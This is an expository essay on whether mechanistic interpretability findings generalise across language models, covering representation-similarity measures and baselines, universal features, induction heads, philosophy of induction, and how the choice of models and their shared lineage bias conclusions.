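A researcher who can choose the level of comparison after seeing the results can nearly always report either agreement or disagreement. The level should therefore be part of the claim, and the claim's intended use can help determine which level to choose. An auditor who plans to repeat a procedure on a new model needs the two models to agree in function. An auditor who wants to reuse a probe from an old model without refitting it needs them to agree down to the coordinates.

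*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) offers a way to test whether two models implement the same algorithm without first describing that algorithm. It proves that similarity of representations is both necessary and sufficient for this kind of equivalence. This would help with language models, whose algorithms are mostly unknown, but the test depends on measuring similarity well.

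### Why raw coordinates cannot be compared

Two networks can have the same mechanism but different activations. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes, so neuron 412 in one model won't necessarily play the same role as neuron 412 in another. The same is true of attention heads within a layer.

The residual stream allows even more freedom. Its coordinates have no fixed meaning, because components write to it and read from it through weight matrices. With suitable treatment of the normalisation steps, one could rotate the whole stream and adjust the matrices to match without changing the outputs. Suppose one model represents sentiment along the direction (1, 0) and another along (0, 1). The cosine similarity of the two directions is 0, but the models may use them in the same way.

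McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, measured the size of this effect in nine refits of Pythia-70m. He used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to reconstruct each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers treat these directions as the model's features. When he applied an autoencoder trained on one refit to the others, explained variance was negative in most layers and as low as −2.11, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction and 0 is the result of always guessing the average activation. After he fitted a single rotation between the two models' activations, the same autoencoder's explained variance rose to between 0.85 and 0.99. By his tests, the fitted rotations were indistinguishable from random ones. Refits of a model this small thus seem to have almost nothing in common in their raw coordinates, even though a rotation recovers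 most of the structure.

Researchers have three main ways to handle this problem. One is **matching**, which pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, as Li and colleagues did with their image classifiers. Units count as similar if they have similar activity on the same inputs, so their numbering doesn't matter. If several units can be paired with the same unit, the result can exaggerate how much the models share. One-to-one matching, which finds the set of pairs with the highest total similarity, prevents this.

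Another method is to fit a **linear map** from one model's activations to the other's. McCann's rotation, known as orthogonal Procrustes, is the strictest common version because it preserves all distances and angles. A general linear map can also stretch and flatten, so researchers can use it to compare models of different widths and, for example, to carry a direction associated with misalignment from one model family to another. A good fit is weaker evidence when the map has more freedom, because the map itself may be creating the resemblance. Researchers therefore need to test a map on inputs they did not use to fit it.

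The third is a **similarity score**, which avoids coordinates by comparing how each model arranges the same set of inputs. The most popular is linear CKA (centred kernel alignment). Let R and R′ be tables of activations from two models, with one row per input and one column per neuron, and with each column shifted so that its average is zero. Then

CKA = ‖R′ᵀR‖² / (‖RᵀR‖ ‖R′ᵀR′‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if the two tables differ only by a rotation, a reflection or a change of scale, and 0 if no column in one correlates with any column in the other. CKA summarises the whole arrangement of inputs. A nearest-neighbour score is more local: for each input, it takes the ten most similar inputs in each model and computes how far the two lists overlap.

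A high similarity score does not guarantee that two models behave alike. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) compared image classifiers trained to resist small malicious changes to their inputs. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, more resistant models had more similar representations by all four measures, but their predictions agreed less often. The two measures of overall arrangement gave higher similarity for images on which the models disagreed than for images on which they agreed. Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement to the final layer, which turns representations into answers, and found that retraining it brought the predictions closer together. On two other datasets, most measures showed no clear link between resistance and similarity on ordinary images. Similarity scores are therefore a poor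 substitute for functional tests such as ablation, which take into account how the rest of the network uses a representation.

### Null baselines

A similarity score of 0.2 or 0.9 means little without knowing what unrelated models would score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proves that, with a fixed number of inputs, widening the layers pushes the estimated CKA score towards 1 whatever the true similarity. Random vectors in a wide enough layer are nearly perpendicular, so any two such layers seem to arrange the inputs in the same way. The hypothesis in the title holds that models become more alike as they grow, but larger models also tend to be wider, so their CKA scores could rise for that reason alone. To correct for this, researchers can shuffle the inputs in one model many times, recompute the score each time, and use the results as a baseline.

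A follow-up, *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), links the baseline to effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the activations vary appreciably. Effective dimension may describe the problem better than width does. Reducing all models to 128 dimensions barely changed how baseline-corrected CKA varied with model size in BLOOMZ, a family of language models.

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) used a fuller set of controls in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. They recorded activations from 162 vision models for 22,248 photographs of objects. For each model, they computed the similarity between every pair of photographs and decomposed the table of similarities into 50 dimensions. Each dimension is a list of weights, one per photograph, which might, for example, be high for animals or for red things. Because the photographs were the same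 for all models, the dimensions could be compared directly.

They then matched dimensions one to one between every two models, with squared cosine similarity as the raw score s. To find out how high s could be by chance, they shuffled the photographs 1,000 times, repeated the matching, and took the 95th percentile as a threshold a. The corrected score is

(s − a) / (1 − a), or 0 if s is below a

A dimension's universality is its average corrected score over all the other models. The same procedure gave the following averages for random noise, raw pixels and untrained networks:

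| What was scored | Compared with | Average universality |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Trained models | 0.030 |
| Image pixels | Trained models | 0.031 |
| Untrained networks | Trained models | 0.047 |
| Trained models | Trained models | 0.196 |
| Untrained networks | Untrained networks | 0.223 |

Noise scores slightly above zero because about 5 per cent of chance matches exceed the threshold and the rest count as zero rather than as negative numbers. Untrained networks are barely more similar to trained ones than noise is, so most of what trained models share must come from training. But untrained networks resemble one another at least as much as trained ones do, which Mahner and colleagues attribute to the images and to the constraints of the architectures. A team that compared only untrained networks could therefore have reported strong universality even though the models had learned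 nothing.

The scores are also easier to interpret against an upper limit. When Mahner and colleagues repeated the decomposition on the same model with different random starts, the median agreement was 0.84. The most universal dimension scored 0.54, or 64 per cent of that. They note that the true upper limit is probably lower, because they varied only the decomposition and did not retrain any models. Retraining would have shown how much of the gap comes from differences in architecture and data, and how much from chance in training.

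The study also suggests that researchers may overestimate how much models have in common. Human raters failed to find a pattern in 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions, but in only 4 per cent of the most universal ones. Yet the universal dimensions were no more important to a model's overall similarity table than the less universal ones. Researchers who report only the features they can name will therefore tend to report the shared ones and leave out much of what is specific to each model.

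### Universal neurons and features

The share of a language model's parts that recur in other models also depends on how a match is defined. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, compared five refits of GPT-2 small on five million tokens. For each neuron, they took the highest correlation with any neuron in another refit and subtracted the highest correlation with any neuron in a randomly rotated copy of the same layer. The rotated copy contains the same information but has no meaningful individual neurons, so the difference shows whether the neurons themselves match. Three quarters of the way through training, 11.3 per cent of neurons were universal with a cutoff of 0.4, about 5.7 per cent with a cutoff of 0.5, and 2.4 per cent with a cutoff of 0.6.

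Nandan and colleagues report that switching off the few universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, while switching off the non-universal neurons had little effect. But most neurons in GPT-2 small have no close counterpart in a refit with the same architecture, so individual neurons are poor units for a general claim.

Features from sparse autoencoders seem to match much better across models, but McCann argues that the high match rate is misleading. McCann compared the dictionaries of autoencoders trained separately on the nine Pythia-70m refits. In the intermediate layers, at least 99 per cent of features had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.5. Other researchers have taken similar figures as evidence of universality. But the activations of these refits differ by what looks like a random rotation, which makes the figure hard to explain. If the rotation is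 random, the dictionaries should be rotated too, and even the best match among several thousand random directions would rarely reach 0.3. The autoencoders may all have started from the same random directions and stayed close to them, in which case the matches would not be evidence about the models.

A more demanding test is whether a feature is active on the same tokens in both models. McCann ran one refit's autoencoder on the activations of the others and correlated each feature's activity across the two models. Without a rotation, the average correlation was close to zero. With the fitted rotation, it was 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the layer, and 15 to 51 per cent of features had a correlation above 0.5. By this measure, at most about half of the features in these nine small models are universal, compared with 99 per cent by another measure.

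## Judging whether there is reason to expect the finding in other models

McCann found that up to half of the features in nine small models recur in one another. To expect the same in a tenth model, researchers need a reason to think it resembles those nine, and a longer list of examples does not always provide one. For centuries, Europeans saw only white swans and wrongly concluded that all swans are white, but Australia has black ones. Chemists, on the other hand, measure the melting point of a few samples of an element and publish it as the melting point of every sample.

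### Why one case can be enough

The philosopher John Stuart Mill asked why a single instance is sometimes enough to establish a general law, while in other cases many instances with no known exceptions establish very little. *A Material Theory of Induction* (Norton, 2003) illustrates the question with two inferences of the same form. Some samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C, so all samples of bismuth do. Some samples of wax melt at 91 °C, so all samples of wax do. Chemistry textbooks rely on inferences like the one about bismuth, but the one about wax is unreliable. The two inferences differ only in subject matter, so no rule about their form can explain why one is better.

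The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that the choice of property matters too. Call an emerald "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", although the two claims make different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. Grue is artificial, but the same problem arises naturally in interpretability. Suppose a team finds a mechanism in layer 12 of a 24-layer model, which is also halfway through the model. In a 48-layer model, "layer 12" and "halfway through" are different places, and the original result doesn't show which one to expect.

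The philosopher W. V. Quine pointed out that green is a natural kind term and grue is not. Norton replies that nobody has a universal account of natural kinds, and that in practice scientists find them among the central terms of their current theories. Interpretability does not yet have many theories from which to draw such terms.

Norton argues that facts about the subject matter license each induction. Samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, so one sample is a good guide to the rest. This doesn't hold for wax, because the name covers various mixtures of hydrocarbons whose properties differ. Norton calls the licensing fact a material postulate. It can have exceptions, such as sulphur, which has several forms with different melting points. It also covers only some properties. Samples of bismuth, for example, may well differ in shape.

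By this standard, "language model" is more like "wax" than "bismuth", because it covers networks with different data, sizes and post-training. Separate training runs of one model are the closest thing the field has to samples of an element, but even they are alike only in some respects. Trott found that previous-token heads formed at the same point in training across runs, but not always in the same layer.

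Norton argues that naming the fact that licenses a generalization helps control the risk of a wrong conclusion, because one can then collect evidence about that fact. The bare rule that unobserved cases resemble observed ones provides no good way to estimate this risk. Before chemists could tell elements and compounds from mixtures, for example, they found it hard to know which properties of a substance would be the same in every sample. A team that has found a circuit in three models can ask what causes models to develop it and test that cause, which may be more useful than finding the circuit in a fourth model.

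Researchers also have to learn the licensing facts from experience, so the theory seems to lead to a regress. Norton argues that this regress is neither infinite nor demonstrably harmful. *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, which defends Norton, cites a better objection from the philosopher Thomas Kelly, that people sometimes seem to generalise rationally without knowing any relevant local facts. Interpretability researchers are often in this position. If twelve varied models share a circuit and nobody knows why, most people would still expect to find it in a thirteenth. A defender of Norton could answer that random sampling is itself a licensing fact. If a team picks models at random from a list, it can calculate how likely it is to miss the exceptions without knowing why the models are alike. But this supports conclusions only about the models on the list, not about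 one that a developer releases next year.

### Whether variety helps

Most researchers would rather see a circuit in three unrelated models than in three training runs of the same model. The general principle, called the variety-of-evidence thesis, is that more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal. Claveau and Grenier show in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* that this principle has exceptions. They distinguish two kinds of variety. Evidence can come from sources with different reasons for error, such as different teams or instruments, or it can concern different consequences of the hypothesis.

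In their model, a reliable source reports correctly whether a consequence holds, while an unreliable one gives the same report whatever the facts. Two positive reports always confirm more if the sources' reliability is fully independent than if it is fully shared. But testing two consequences is not always better than testing one consequence twice. In one example, the hypothesis starts with a probability of 50 per cent. Each consequence has a 33 per cent chance of holding if the hypothesis is true and a 1 per cent chance if it is false. The source has a 75 per cent chance of being reliable and, if it is unreliable, a 33 per cent chance of always reporting positively. One positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis to 79 per cent. A second positive report from the same source on the same consequence adds no information, so the probability stays at 79 per cent. If the second report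 is instead on a different consequence, the probability falls to 67 per cent, because the two consequences would seldom hold together and a biased source becomes a more likely explanation.

An interpretability team's software could be a source of this kind. If it counts garbled output as compliance, it may find a "refusal direction" in every model, and a long run of successes should make readers suspicious of the software. However, the exception can arise only if p + q < 1, where p is the probability that a consequence holds if the hypothesis is true and q is the probability that it holds if the hypothesis is false. Suppose the hypothesis is that nine in ten models have a circuit, and that at least one in ten would have it even if the hypothesis were false. Then p is 0.9 and q is at least 0.1, so p + q is at least 1, and in this probability model a test on a new network always adds more support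 than a repeat on the old one.

Claveau and Grenier find further exceptions when sources share only some of their reasons for error, and conclude that the thesis is at best a rule of thumb. Landes (2021), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, replies that the counterexamples in Claveau's earlier work disappear under a more natural measure of partial independence. Schupbach, in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, thinks that probabilistic independence is the wrong notion of variety. He suggests an eliminative account, on which varied evidence is valuable because it rules out competing hypotheses. The thesis does not hold in general on this account either, since Landes (2020), in *Variety of evidence and the elimination of hypotheses*, constructs cases in which the less diverse evidence confirms more strongly under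 many eliminative definitions of variety.

A good way to judge whether a new model is worth testing is to ask which competing explanation it would rule out. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, trained a two-layer transformer with 3 million weights four times, from different starting weights. They estimated how much each attention head contributes to predicting or suppressing particular tokens, and mapped the results. The four maps were very similar. In the main model they noticed a previously unknown structure, the "spacing fin", made up of predictions of spaces and line breaks. They say spaces matter so much in this model partly because its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, often left spaces as separate tokens. Since the runs agree, such a structure is unlikely to be due to luck in the starting weights. But more runs with the same tokenizer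 could not show whether it would appear with a different one.

### What networks have in common

Simon and colleagues describe a deep learning system by its architecture, data, task and learning rule, which includes how the weights are initialised. A fact that justifies generalising about networks presumably concerns one or more of these, so four arguments seem possible.

An argument from the training objective has three premises:

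1. Developers train every model in the population to predict the next token.
2. A certain operation makes these predictions much better.
3. The architecture can perform the operation, training can find it, and no alternative does the job as well at a similar cost.

If all three premises are true, well-trained models will probably perform the operation. This is a reason to expect a shared function, but not the same layer or head number. The third premise is the hardest to establish, because researchers who have found one way to do something seldom know whether there are others. In the group networks that Chughtai and colleagues studied, the general algorithm was the same every time, but the representations used varied between seeds.

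One argument for expecting a finding in other models is that models learn from text about the same world. If a pattern in that text is common and useful for prediction, models should come to represent it whatever their architecture. By this argument, models should share widely used concepts, such as sentiment, and differ in whatever depends on one developer's filtering, mix of languages or tokenizer. Outsiders often cannot check how similar models' training data is, because many developers do not publish it. Even if current models learn from similar text, a future model may be trained on mostly different text.

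Architecture can make a mechanism impossible. Induction heads, for example, need another head in an earlier layer, so a one-layer transformer cannot have them. Architecture can also make networks similar without any training, which is part of how Mahner and colleagues explain why untrained vision networks resembled one another. A finding that follows from the transformer architecture alone should hold for transformers trained on any data, but there is no reason to expect it in other architectures.

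The fourth argument is that training favours simple solutions. Many different settings of the weights can fit the same data. If training tends to find the simplest solution, and one is clearly simpler than the rest, separate networks should arrive at it. If several are equally simple, chance will decide which one a network learns. Simon and colleagues list common inductive biases, which are shared tendencies to prefer some solutions to others, among the regularities found across deep learning systems. But the argument is circular unless "simple" has a definition that does not depend on what networks turn out to learn. Norton raises the same problem about limiting induction to "uniform" classes, if "uniform" only means that induction works for them.

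### Induction heads as a test case

Trott explains why training should produce induction heads, which predict that earlier sequences of tokens will repeat. Tracking earlier sequences is an intuitive way to predict upcoming tokens, which is what the model is trained to do. Researchers also defined the function in terms of tokens, the units that models work with, rather than a human concept that a model might lack. If we add the premise that ordinary text contains many repetitions, we have a reason to expect induction heads in every well-trained transformer with at least two layers.

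Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 transformers over the course of training and ablated attention heads more than 50,000 times. They identified induction heads by running the models on a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence again. Patterns in language don't help predict random tokens, so a head that predicts the repeat correctly must be using the first copy. They saw induction heads form early in training in models of every size with more than one layer.

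At about the same time, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the models suddenly got better at in-context learning, which means using earlier text to predict later text. Olsson and colleagues measured this by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. To test whether the heads caused the improvement, they altered the architecture so that induction heads formed at a different point in training, and the improvement moved to the same point. Norton's advice calls for this kind of evidence because it tests a cause instead of adding another example.

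Olsson and colleagues then went further and hypothesized that induction heads might carry out most in-context learning in large models. They rated the evidence as strong and causal in small attention-only models, but as medium and only correlational in large models.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with another candidate, function vector heads. These heads carry a compact summary of a task that the prompt demonstrates by example. To find them, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task correctly. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts. A head's score is

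score = P(correct answer with the replacement) − P(correct answer without it)

A high score means the head's usual output is enough to restore part of the missing task. Yin and Steinhardt tested seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and one Llama 2 model, with between 70 million and 7 billion weights. For each of 19 tasks, they gave each model ten examples and a new question, and measured how accuracy fell as they ablated more heads of each kind.

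Induction heads and function vector heads were mostly distinct. In seven models, no head was in the top 2 per cent on both scores, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. But heads that scored high on one measure also tended to score fairly high on the other, so ablating induction heads could remove some of the function vector mechanism too. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the ablations while sparing the top heads of the other kind. In models with more than a billion weights, ablating induction heads then reduced accuracy about as little as ablating random heads, while ablating function vector heads still reduced it a lot.

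This contradicts earlier work such as *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024). Yin and Steinhardt give three reasons for the disagreement. Earlier ablation studies had not separated the two kinds of head. Some had used only small models, and in the smallest model that Yin and Steinhardt tested, both kinds mattered about equally. They consider the choice of measure the most important reason. Olsson and colleagues had used "in-context learning" for a different property, measured as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. On that measure, ablating induction heads did more damage than ablating function vector heads in models with more than 345 million weights, although the gap shrank as models grew.

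Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function vector heads begin as induction heads during training, and they never saw the reverse. They speculate that learning induction helps models develop the more effective function vector mechanism. If they are right, the training objective is a good reason to expect induction heads to form, but not to expect them to keep the same role in a larger model.

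Later work shows that the role of induction heads also depends on architecture. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares an ordinary transformer with one that gained layers during training and one that passes its activations through some of its layers more than once. The last two relied more on induction heads than the ordinary one, both for learning from examples and for predicting later tokens. Function vector heads still mattered more than induction heads for learning from examples in all three models.

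The circuit around induction heads can also be larger than the original pair of heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) used sequences in which the rule for the next token depends on a hidden context. "Context matching" heads carried information about that context. In every model tested, ablating them reduced accuracy much more than ablating an equal number of random heads, and it made the induction heads worse at learning where to attend.

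The evidence that induction heads exist across models is much stronger than the evidence for any general claim about their importance. There is a plausible argument, based on the training objective, the data and the architecture, that models will form them, and results from dozens of models support it. The argument does not establish that they are important, because a model can meet the same objective by using its context in another way. The claim that function vector heads matter more in large models also needs further testing, because the largest of the twelve models studied had 7 billion weights and only one model came from outside the Pythia and GPT-2 families.

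### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues combined several of these reasons into a general claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as models improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world. They start from the premise that texts and images record the same reality. They argue that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so training on more tasks and data leaves fewer options. Larger models are better able to find a good representation, and networks' tendency to learn simple solutions narrows the options further. As evidence, they reported that more capable vision models had representations more similar to one another, and that better language models had representations more similar to those of vision models.

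Trott notes that if the hypothesis is correct, larger and better language models might also converge on more similar mechanisms. Results from one large model would then generalize well to another. Results from small models would generalize less well to large ones, which is consistent with the changing importance of induction heads.

The main criticism of the hypothesis is about how similarity is measured. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* showed that some similarity scores can rise with model size merely because larger models are wider, so a rising score supports the hypothesis only if the rise remains after comparison with a null baseline. The results in *From Plato to Aristotle* suggest that correcting for width alone might not be enough.

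Mahner and colleagues' chance-corrected scores support the claim that training gives vision models some shared structure. But the study did not test whether the models converged as they improved, so it leaves that hypothesis open.

Even if representations converge, models may use them differently, as Klabunde and colleagues' image classifiers did. Convergence might therefore help an auditor reuse a probe, but it would not be enough to predict the effect of an ablation.

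### Traits from post-training

The arguments for convergence mostly concern pretraining, where developers share an objective and much of their data. Many safety-relevant traits, such as refusal, come largely from post-training, where each developer decides what the model should do, collects its own examples and chooses how to reward good answers. Two companies may therefore both train their models to refuse dangerous requests and end up with models that do so through different internal mechanisms.

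The best reason to expect a finding about refusal to hold in other models is that post-training starts from a pretrained model. Suppose pretraining has already given most models a representation of harmful requests, because the distinction between harmful and harmless is common in human writing. Suppose also that post-training changes the weights only as much as necessary. Connecting the existing representation to refusals would then take a smaller change than learning a separate response to each dangerous topic. If both premises hold, models from different developers should represent harmfulness in similar ways. How that representation leads to a refusal, and how many directions are involved, could still depend on the post-training recipe.

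Either premise could fail. A long post-training run with strong rewards may change a model so much that assuming the smallest change no longer gives a good prediction. A developer that trains its model on a narrow set of forbidden topics may produce several separate triggers. The outputs on the training prompts could look much the same in each case.

The argument is weaker still for traits that developers do not train for deliberately. If a tendency to recognise tests is a side effect of other training, for example, no shared objective selects for it directly, and its mechanism may depend on details that developers do not know they share. Two models may also share a mechanism only because their developers fine-tuned them on the same public set of conversations, just as Wang and colleagues' four refits shared a tokenizer's effects. A third developer's model may then lack the mechanism.

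Researchers can test whether a mechanism comes from pretraining by post-training one base model in several ways. If the same mechanism appears each time, the base model is a likely source, and the arguments about shared objectives and data become relevant. If the mechanism changes with the post-training, results from one developer's chat models are weak evidence about another's.

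## Choosing which models to test

Even when researchers have good reason to expect a finding in other models, they still need to test some of them. In a random sample, every model in the population would have a known chance of selection, and the sample would tend to resemble the population. Released models are not a random sample, because developers abandon training runs that go badly and publish only some of the networks they finish. Researchers then choose from the released models, usually for practical reasons. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, write that the choice of model is often "left uninterrogated".

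### Why researchers keep studying the same models

Findings about a model's internals require access to its weights and activations, so nearly all of them come from open-weight models. *Modelpedia* (2026) catalogues 1,026 findings about released models, extracted by a language model from papers at ICLR, a large machine learning conference. Almost none of its findings about closed models rest on changing something inside the model.

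Among open-weight models, researchers favour those with good software for studying them. *Pando* (2026), a test of interpretability methods, fine-tuned 720 copies of one Gemma 2 chat model with 2 billion weights to make yes-or-no decisions by known rules. The team chose that model because experiments on it run fast and because sparse autoencoders and circuit-tracing software for it already existed. The choice suited their purpose, but each such choice gives the next team another reason to use the same model.

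Small models are also cheaper to run. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, traced model use in 74,029 papers on language technology. Papers that used open-weight models used a median of three. Among mentions where the model's size was known, the median size was 8 billion weights, and 44 per cent were of models with 7 or 8 billion. Most of these papers are not about interpretability. Many interpretability studies use much smaller models, such as the Pythia models in Trott's study of previous-token heads. Size can change a conclusion, as Yin and Steinhardt found for induction heads, and more tests on small models would not have revealed this.

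Researchers can keep focusing on a well-known model after it has become less important. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on how transformers handle syntax. Of more than 3,000 results, 30 per cent came from BERT alone and 58 per cent from BERT and its variants. The four most studied models (BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and a multilingual BERT) supplied 62 per cent. Graichen and colleagues attribute BERT's dominance mainly to its early release, strong performance and suitability for many questions. Only 13 per cent of the studies compared models that read in both directions, as BERT does, with models that predict the next token, as current chat models do. Much of this literature is therefore of limited use to a reader who wants to know how chat models handle syntax.

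The most popular models in recent work are different. The findings in *Modelpedia* mostly concern the Llama, GPT and Mistral families. The catalogue may overstate this, because it covers only the papers that ranked highest in a keyword search, and the search gave points for naming well-known models such as Llama 3. But Meta, which develops Llama, is also the clear leader in Dong and colleagues' much larger count. Of the 22,883 papers that used open-weight models, 15,126 used one from Meta and 8,788 used one from Alibaba, which develops Qwen.

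Researchers' choice of model also depends on where they work. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, estimates that 37.1 per cent of papers with authors at Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, compared with 9.2 per cent of papers with no visible link to China. Use of Llama and Mistral fell between 2025 and 2026. If two teams in different countries reach different conclusions, or a result from 2024 fails to replicate in 2026, one possible reason is that the studies used different model families.

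Readers also see only the results that researchers publish. Suppose that ten teams each look for a circuit in a different model, five find it, and only those five write a paper. Anyone counting papers will see five successes in five attempts. *Modelpedia* makes the related complaint that an observation about a model earns recognition only as a full paper and is "effectively lost" in an appendix. Most of the catalogue's findings from ICLR 2025 concern a single model, and readers usually cannot tell whether the researchers tried others first.

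A study can also miss exceptions if researchers leave out awkward models. One study of evaluation awareness, for example, excluded Qwen. Leaving out a model is legitimate if the researchers could have applied the rule for excluding it before running the experiment. *Pando* kept only models that scored above 95 per cent on the yes-or-no task, because the experiment required networks that had learned the rules, and its conclusions apply to such networks. A team studying refusal can set aside a model that never refuses. But a team that drops a model because ablation made its output incoherent has discarded a result.

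### Models with common ancestors

Models from different companies can be related. Milička notes that developers train on similar data, such as the web archive Common Crawl, and that newer models learn partly from text written by older ones, which some developers include on purpose and the rest cannot easily filter out. He concludes that researchers may have to establish general claims about models by reasoning rather than by testing many of them. Reasoning helps, but testing related models still provides some evidence. It provides less than testing the same number of independent models would, and how much less depends on how strongly the results correlate.

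Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones by training them on the large models' outputs, so the different sizes in a family may not have learned independently from the same data. Some also distil competitors' models. Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to improve their own models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' outputs (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). Prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models, according to Hsiao (*US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each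 other's models*, 2026).

A model can learn to refuse by imitating Claude's refusals without developing the same internal mechanism as Claude. But if researchers find the same mechanism in two models that both learned from Claude, the shared teacher could explain why. The second model is therefore weaker confirmation than a model that doesn't share a teacher with the first. Outsiders often cannot check whether two models share a teacher.

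One way to look for hidden dependence between models is to compare their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines only multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong, because two good models will agree on most questions simply by being right. Across 349 models on one public leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random guessing. On another leaderboard, with 71 models, they did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. On the first leaderboard, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for two with the same base architecture. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and architecture.

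Unrelated models may share wrong answers more often than random guessing would predict, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Still, comparing errors can reveal links that documentation does not. Google's Text Unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

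Leading closed models may be no more independent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), researchers asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically for human forecasters. The researchers describe the three models as, in effect, "a single oracle with noise". Some correlation would arise even between unrelated forecasters, because an event that nobody could foresee makes everyone wrong in the same direction. Like the leaderboard figures, this result concerns outputs. It gives reason to suspect that models from three laboratories count for fewer than three independent models, but it does not show how similar they are inside.

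*PhyloLM* (2024) reconstructs family trees of models with methods from biology. It computes a distance between every two models from the similarity of their outputs, then applies neighbour joining, an algorithm that builds a tree by repeatedly merging two models or groups that are close to each other relative to the rest. The trees covered 111 open-weight models as well as proprietary ones. Mistral, Gemma, Pythia, Qwen and Bloom each formed a distinct branch, and the Llama models clustered together. *LLM DNA* (2025) describes a similar tree that recovered the progression from Llama 2 to Llama 3 without using release dates. These results suggest that family names are a reasonable first guide to which models are related.

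*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) points out that the PhyloLM tree, which is built from model outputs, has no root and places every tested model at the tip of a branch, so it cannot show that one model descends from another. Comparing weights can sometimes recover the direction of descent, but it might miss the relationship if a model started from its own random weights and learned from another model's outputs.

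A single tree may also be the wrong picture. *Spanner* (2026) introduces a distance based on weights and tests how well a tree fits it. Four models can form two pairs in three ways. For each way, one adds the distance within the first pair to the distance within the second. If the distances come from a tree, the two largest of the three sums are equal. The measure of misfit is

δ = (largest sum − middle sum) / (largest sum − smallest sum)

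which is 0 for a perfect tree and at most 1. Within a documented lineage, the average δ was 0.032, so a tree fits well. Across lineages it was 0.266. That could mean that developers borrow from several sources at once, but it could also mean only that the models are unrelated, since small errors have a large effect on δ when all the distances are about equal. A team choosing models can therefore rely on trees to group close relatives, but not to prove that two groups are independent.

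### Qwen and the random rewards

Research on reinforcement learning has shown the risk of relying on one model family. In this kind of training, a model produces several answers to a problem, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, with different rewards and tested it on the MATH-500 set of mathematics problems. Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by 29.1 percentage points. Rewarding only wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points, and giving rewards at random raised it by 21.4.

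Shao and colleagues then repeated the training on eight more models. Rewarding wrong answers also improved the other Qwen models. In the six Llama and OLMo models, wrong or random rewards nearly always failed to help and sometimes reduced accuracy. Two training methods recently published by other researchers also worked consistently on Qwen models but often failed on others. Anyone who had tested only four Qwen models would have seen four successes and might have wrongly concluded that the reward hardly matters. Testing more Qwen models would have made that conclusion look better supported.

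These experiments show that models from one family can agree with one another where other families differ. They concern the results of training, not internal mechanisms, so they do not show that any internal finding about Qwen fails in other families. But there is no obvious reason why internal findings could not also differ between families.

Researchers still disagree about what makes Qwen different. Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code when solving problems, although it cannot run the code. Its answers were right 60.9 per cent of the time when they included code, compared with 28.0 per cent when they didn't. After training with wrong or random rewards, the share of answers with code rose from 65 per cent to about 90 per cent or more. They later argued that a feature of the training algorithm amplifies whatever a model already tends to do, even if the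 rewards carry no information.

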